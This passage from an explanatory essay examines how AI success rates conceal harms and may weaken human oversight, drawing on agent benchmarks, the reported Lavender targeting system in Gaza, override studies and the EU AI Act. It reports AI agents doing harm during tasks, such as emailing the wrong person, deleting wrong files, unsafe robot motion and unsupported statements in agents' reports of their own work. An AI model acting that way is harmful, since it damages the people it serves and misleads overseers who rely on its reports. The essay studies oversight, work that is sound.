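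By contrast, among one group of robot models in *SafeVLA-Bench*, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but about half of the attempts were safe regardless of the model's success rate. The difference may come from the kind of harm. Emailing the wrong person is a failure to do the task properly, so a more capable agent should do it less often. But a robot can move an object to the right place while moving unsafely, so a model that succeeds more often isn't necessarily safer.

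The WorkBench success rate also leaves out how many of the failures were harmful. WorkBench didn't count harmful actions as successes. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 98% of tasks and did harm in 1.9%, so at least three-quarters of its failures were harmful even after allowing for rounding, compared with fewer than half of GPT-4's. An overseer who remembers when most failures were harmless could underestimate how serious the few remaining ones are.

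Showing only how often an agent follows the rules would leave out how well it performs overall. An agent that did nothing would break very few prohibitions. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), the model that complied with prohibitions most often, at 95.2%, ranked 14th out of 16 overall.

### The reported accuracy of Lavender

Intelligence officers reported 90% accuracy for Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. That figure may have left out harm in more than one of these ways. Most of the public evidence comes from +972 Magazine's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military disputes central parts of their account.

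According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point it marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets. They concluded that it had correctly identified people's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved its general use, and officers no longer had to examine the evidence behind each target.

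One senior officer described spending about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, just to check that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so the army assumed that any woman on the list was an error. This check could not detect men whom Lavender had wrongly marked, so a low rejection rate would not be evidence that the targets were correct.

The reported 90% was a positive predictive value, which is more useful than overall accuracy to someone reviewing a target. If it held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there wrongly. But the senior officer also said that on days without enough targets, the army lowered the score at which it would attack. This would normally add people who were less likely to be militants, so the 90% might no longer have applied.

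It was also unclear who counted as a "Hamas operative". One source said the team training Lavender used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used a similar definition, some of the targets they counted as correct could have been civilians.

Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that the laws of war presume people are civilians, whereas a system like Lavender assigns suspicion based on patterns in data. A book by the head of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 describes a similar system, in which sharing a chat group with a known militant or repeatedly changing phones could make a person seem more suspicious.

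The 90% also excluded the other people a strike might kill. Two of the officers told +972 that, in the first weeks of the war, the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender marked. With a limit of 15, 100 strikes on correctly identified operatives could have killed up to 1,500 civilians without lowering the system's accuracy. That is the maximum under the reported limit, not an estimate of how many died. Nor did the 90% reflect whether a target was home when the strike happened, and the officers said that sometimes he wasn't.

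In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF, Israel's military, denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful, and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike. It also said it does not carry out strikes when that harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

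Some public evidence is hard to reconcile with this denial. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool with the same technology, but it couldn't document when or where the military had used such tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from a British defence think tank, argues that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

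If the officers' account is right, the figure mattered mainly because it led the army to stop requiring proper checks. The senior officer said checks became shorter once staff saw that the system was usually right. But officers were also under pressure to produce more targets, and sources said the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's decisions as orders. The case therefore can't show how knowing the 90% figure affected an individual officer's willingness to override.

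### Has anyone tested the effect on overrides?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people override AI recommendations differently when a success rate leaves out a serious harm, so any effect has to be inferred from other evidence. Yin and colleagues found that people override less when the stated accuracy is higher, and a figure that leaves out harm is higher than one that includes it. If people treat the figure as a general sign of quality, they may become less willing to override harmful recommendations too.

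This is plausible but far from certain. The workers in Yin and colleagues' study were judging speed dates, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. A person who sees an agent about to delete a customer's records might stop it whatever its success rate. An uninformative figure can also make people too careful, as the overall success rate did in Du and colleagues' drone experiment.

Evidence from courts also gives some reason for doubt. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of a risk tool with real judges, who followed its recommendations 70% of the time. The tool had no detectable effect on how often the judges wrongly anticipated reoffending or failed to anticipate it. In another study, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts does not suggest that judges rely on these tools too much. But none of this research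 varied a displayed accuracy figure.

Some judges also seem to override well. In a study of 62 judges summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a minority made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with an address in another state, although such an address did not predict misconduct well. The better judges may have used information that the algorithm lacked, as an overseer needs to do when a success rate leaves out a harm.

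In a simple, direct experiment, all participants would supervise the same agent performing the same tasks. One group would read that the agent completes 97% of tasks, another that it completes 94.1% safely, and a third that it commits a serious breach in 3% of the tasks it completes. Researchers would then count how often each group stopped harmful actions and how often it stopped harmless ones.

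### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to disclose more than a success rate, but it doesn't specify which errors they must measure. Article 15 of the European Commission's text requires them to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used.

Under Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could:

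- change the expected accuracy, or
- create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways.

"When appropriate", they must include the system's performance for the specific groups of people it will be used on, and relevant information about the training and test data.

Article 14 in the European Commission's text requires developers to provide high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected performance and stay aware of automation bias. The stated purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is broader than catching wrong answers.

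These duties could reveal some of the missing harms, but developers might comply without giving the most useful numbers. The maker of the system in the first example could declare 97% accuracy and describe the dangerous cases in words, without saying that the system was wrong in 80% of them. Separate results for Black and White patients might not have exposed the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found if the developer had checked the system's predictions against patients' costs. The three articles don't require a system to display its accuracy beside each recommendation, so an overseer may not see the figure unless their employer passes it on.

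Technical standards could eventually settle some of these questions. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, lists a European standard on accuracy and robustness as under development, but the guide predates the July 2026 amendment to the Act.

That amendment also delayed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The delay was 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

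### Showing an error rate for each harm

An obvious remedy is to show how often the system causes or misses each serious harm alongside its overall success rate. In the first example, the display might read "wrong in 80 of 100 dangerous cases".

Harm rates are hard to estimate mainly because a test records few harms. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Claude Fable 5 did harm in about 13 of 690 tasks, or 1.9%. If those tasks were a random sample of the agent's work, the 95% confidence interval for its true harm rate would run from about 1.1% to 3.2%. The test therefore can't distinguish an agent that does harm in about 110 of every 10,000 tasks from one that does harm in about 320. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many tasks.

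Separate rates for each kind of harm would be even less certain. An agent that deleted the wrong file in one of every 500 tasks, on average, would have about a 25% chance of completing all 690 without doing so. Displaying "0% wrongful deletions" would then report the test result accurately but hide the agent's actual risk of deleting the wrong file.

Developers can get more data on dangerous cases by deliberately testing them. If 1% of ordinary cases are dangerous, developers would need about 10,000 ordinary cases to find 100 dangerous ones, but they could instead select or invent 100. This would give a better estimate of how often the system fails when there is danger. Overseers would also need to know how often danger arises where they use the system, which these tests wouldn't show. Invented cases may also be harder or easier than real ones.

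The choice of test cases can greatly change the measured rate of harm. Claude Fable 5 did harm in 1.9% of WorkBench tasks, while the newer Fable 5.1 was unsafe at least once in five attempts on 62.7% of the tasks in *BARC-Bench*. These figures don't contradict each other, because the tests used different tasks and counted harm differently. But an overseer who saw only one figure could badly misjudge how closely to watch the agent.

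Someone also has to decide which harms to count. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) proposes scoring both whether an agent's actions follow the rules and whether its statements are supported by the data it has seen. A count of forbidden actions would leave out false statements, which overseers would need to know about if they depend on the agent's own report of its work. Any list of harms will omit those its writers didn't foresee.

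Low harm rates might reassure people too much, just as high success rates can. The studies of wording found only weak evidence that an error rate makes people more cautious than the equivalent success rate. Showing "13 of 690 tasks" instead of "1.9%" would reveal how little data the estimate is based on. However, no one seems to have tested whether overseers would take this into account.
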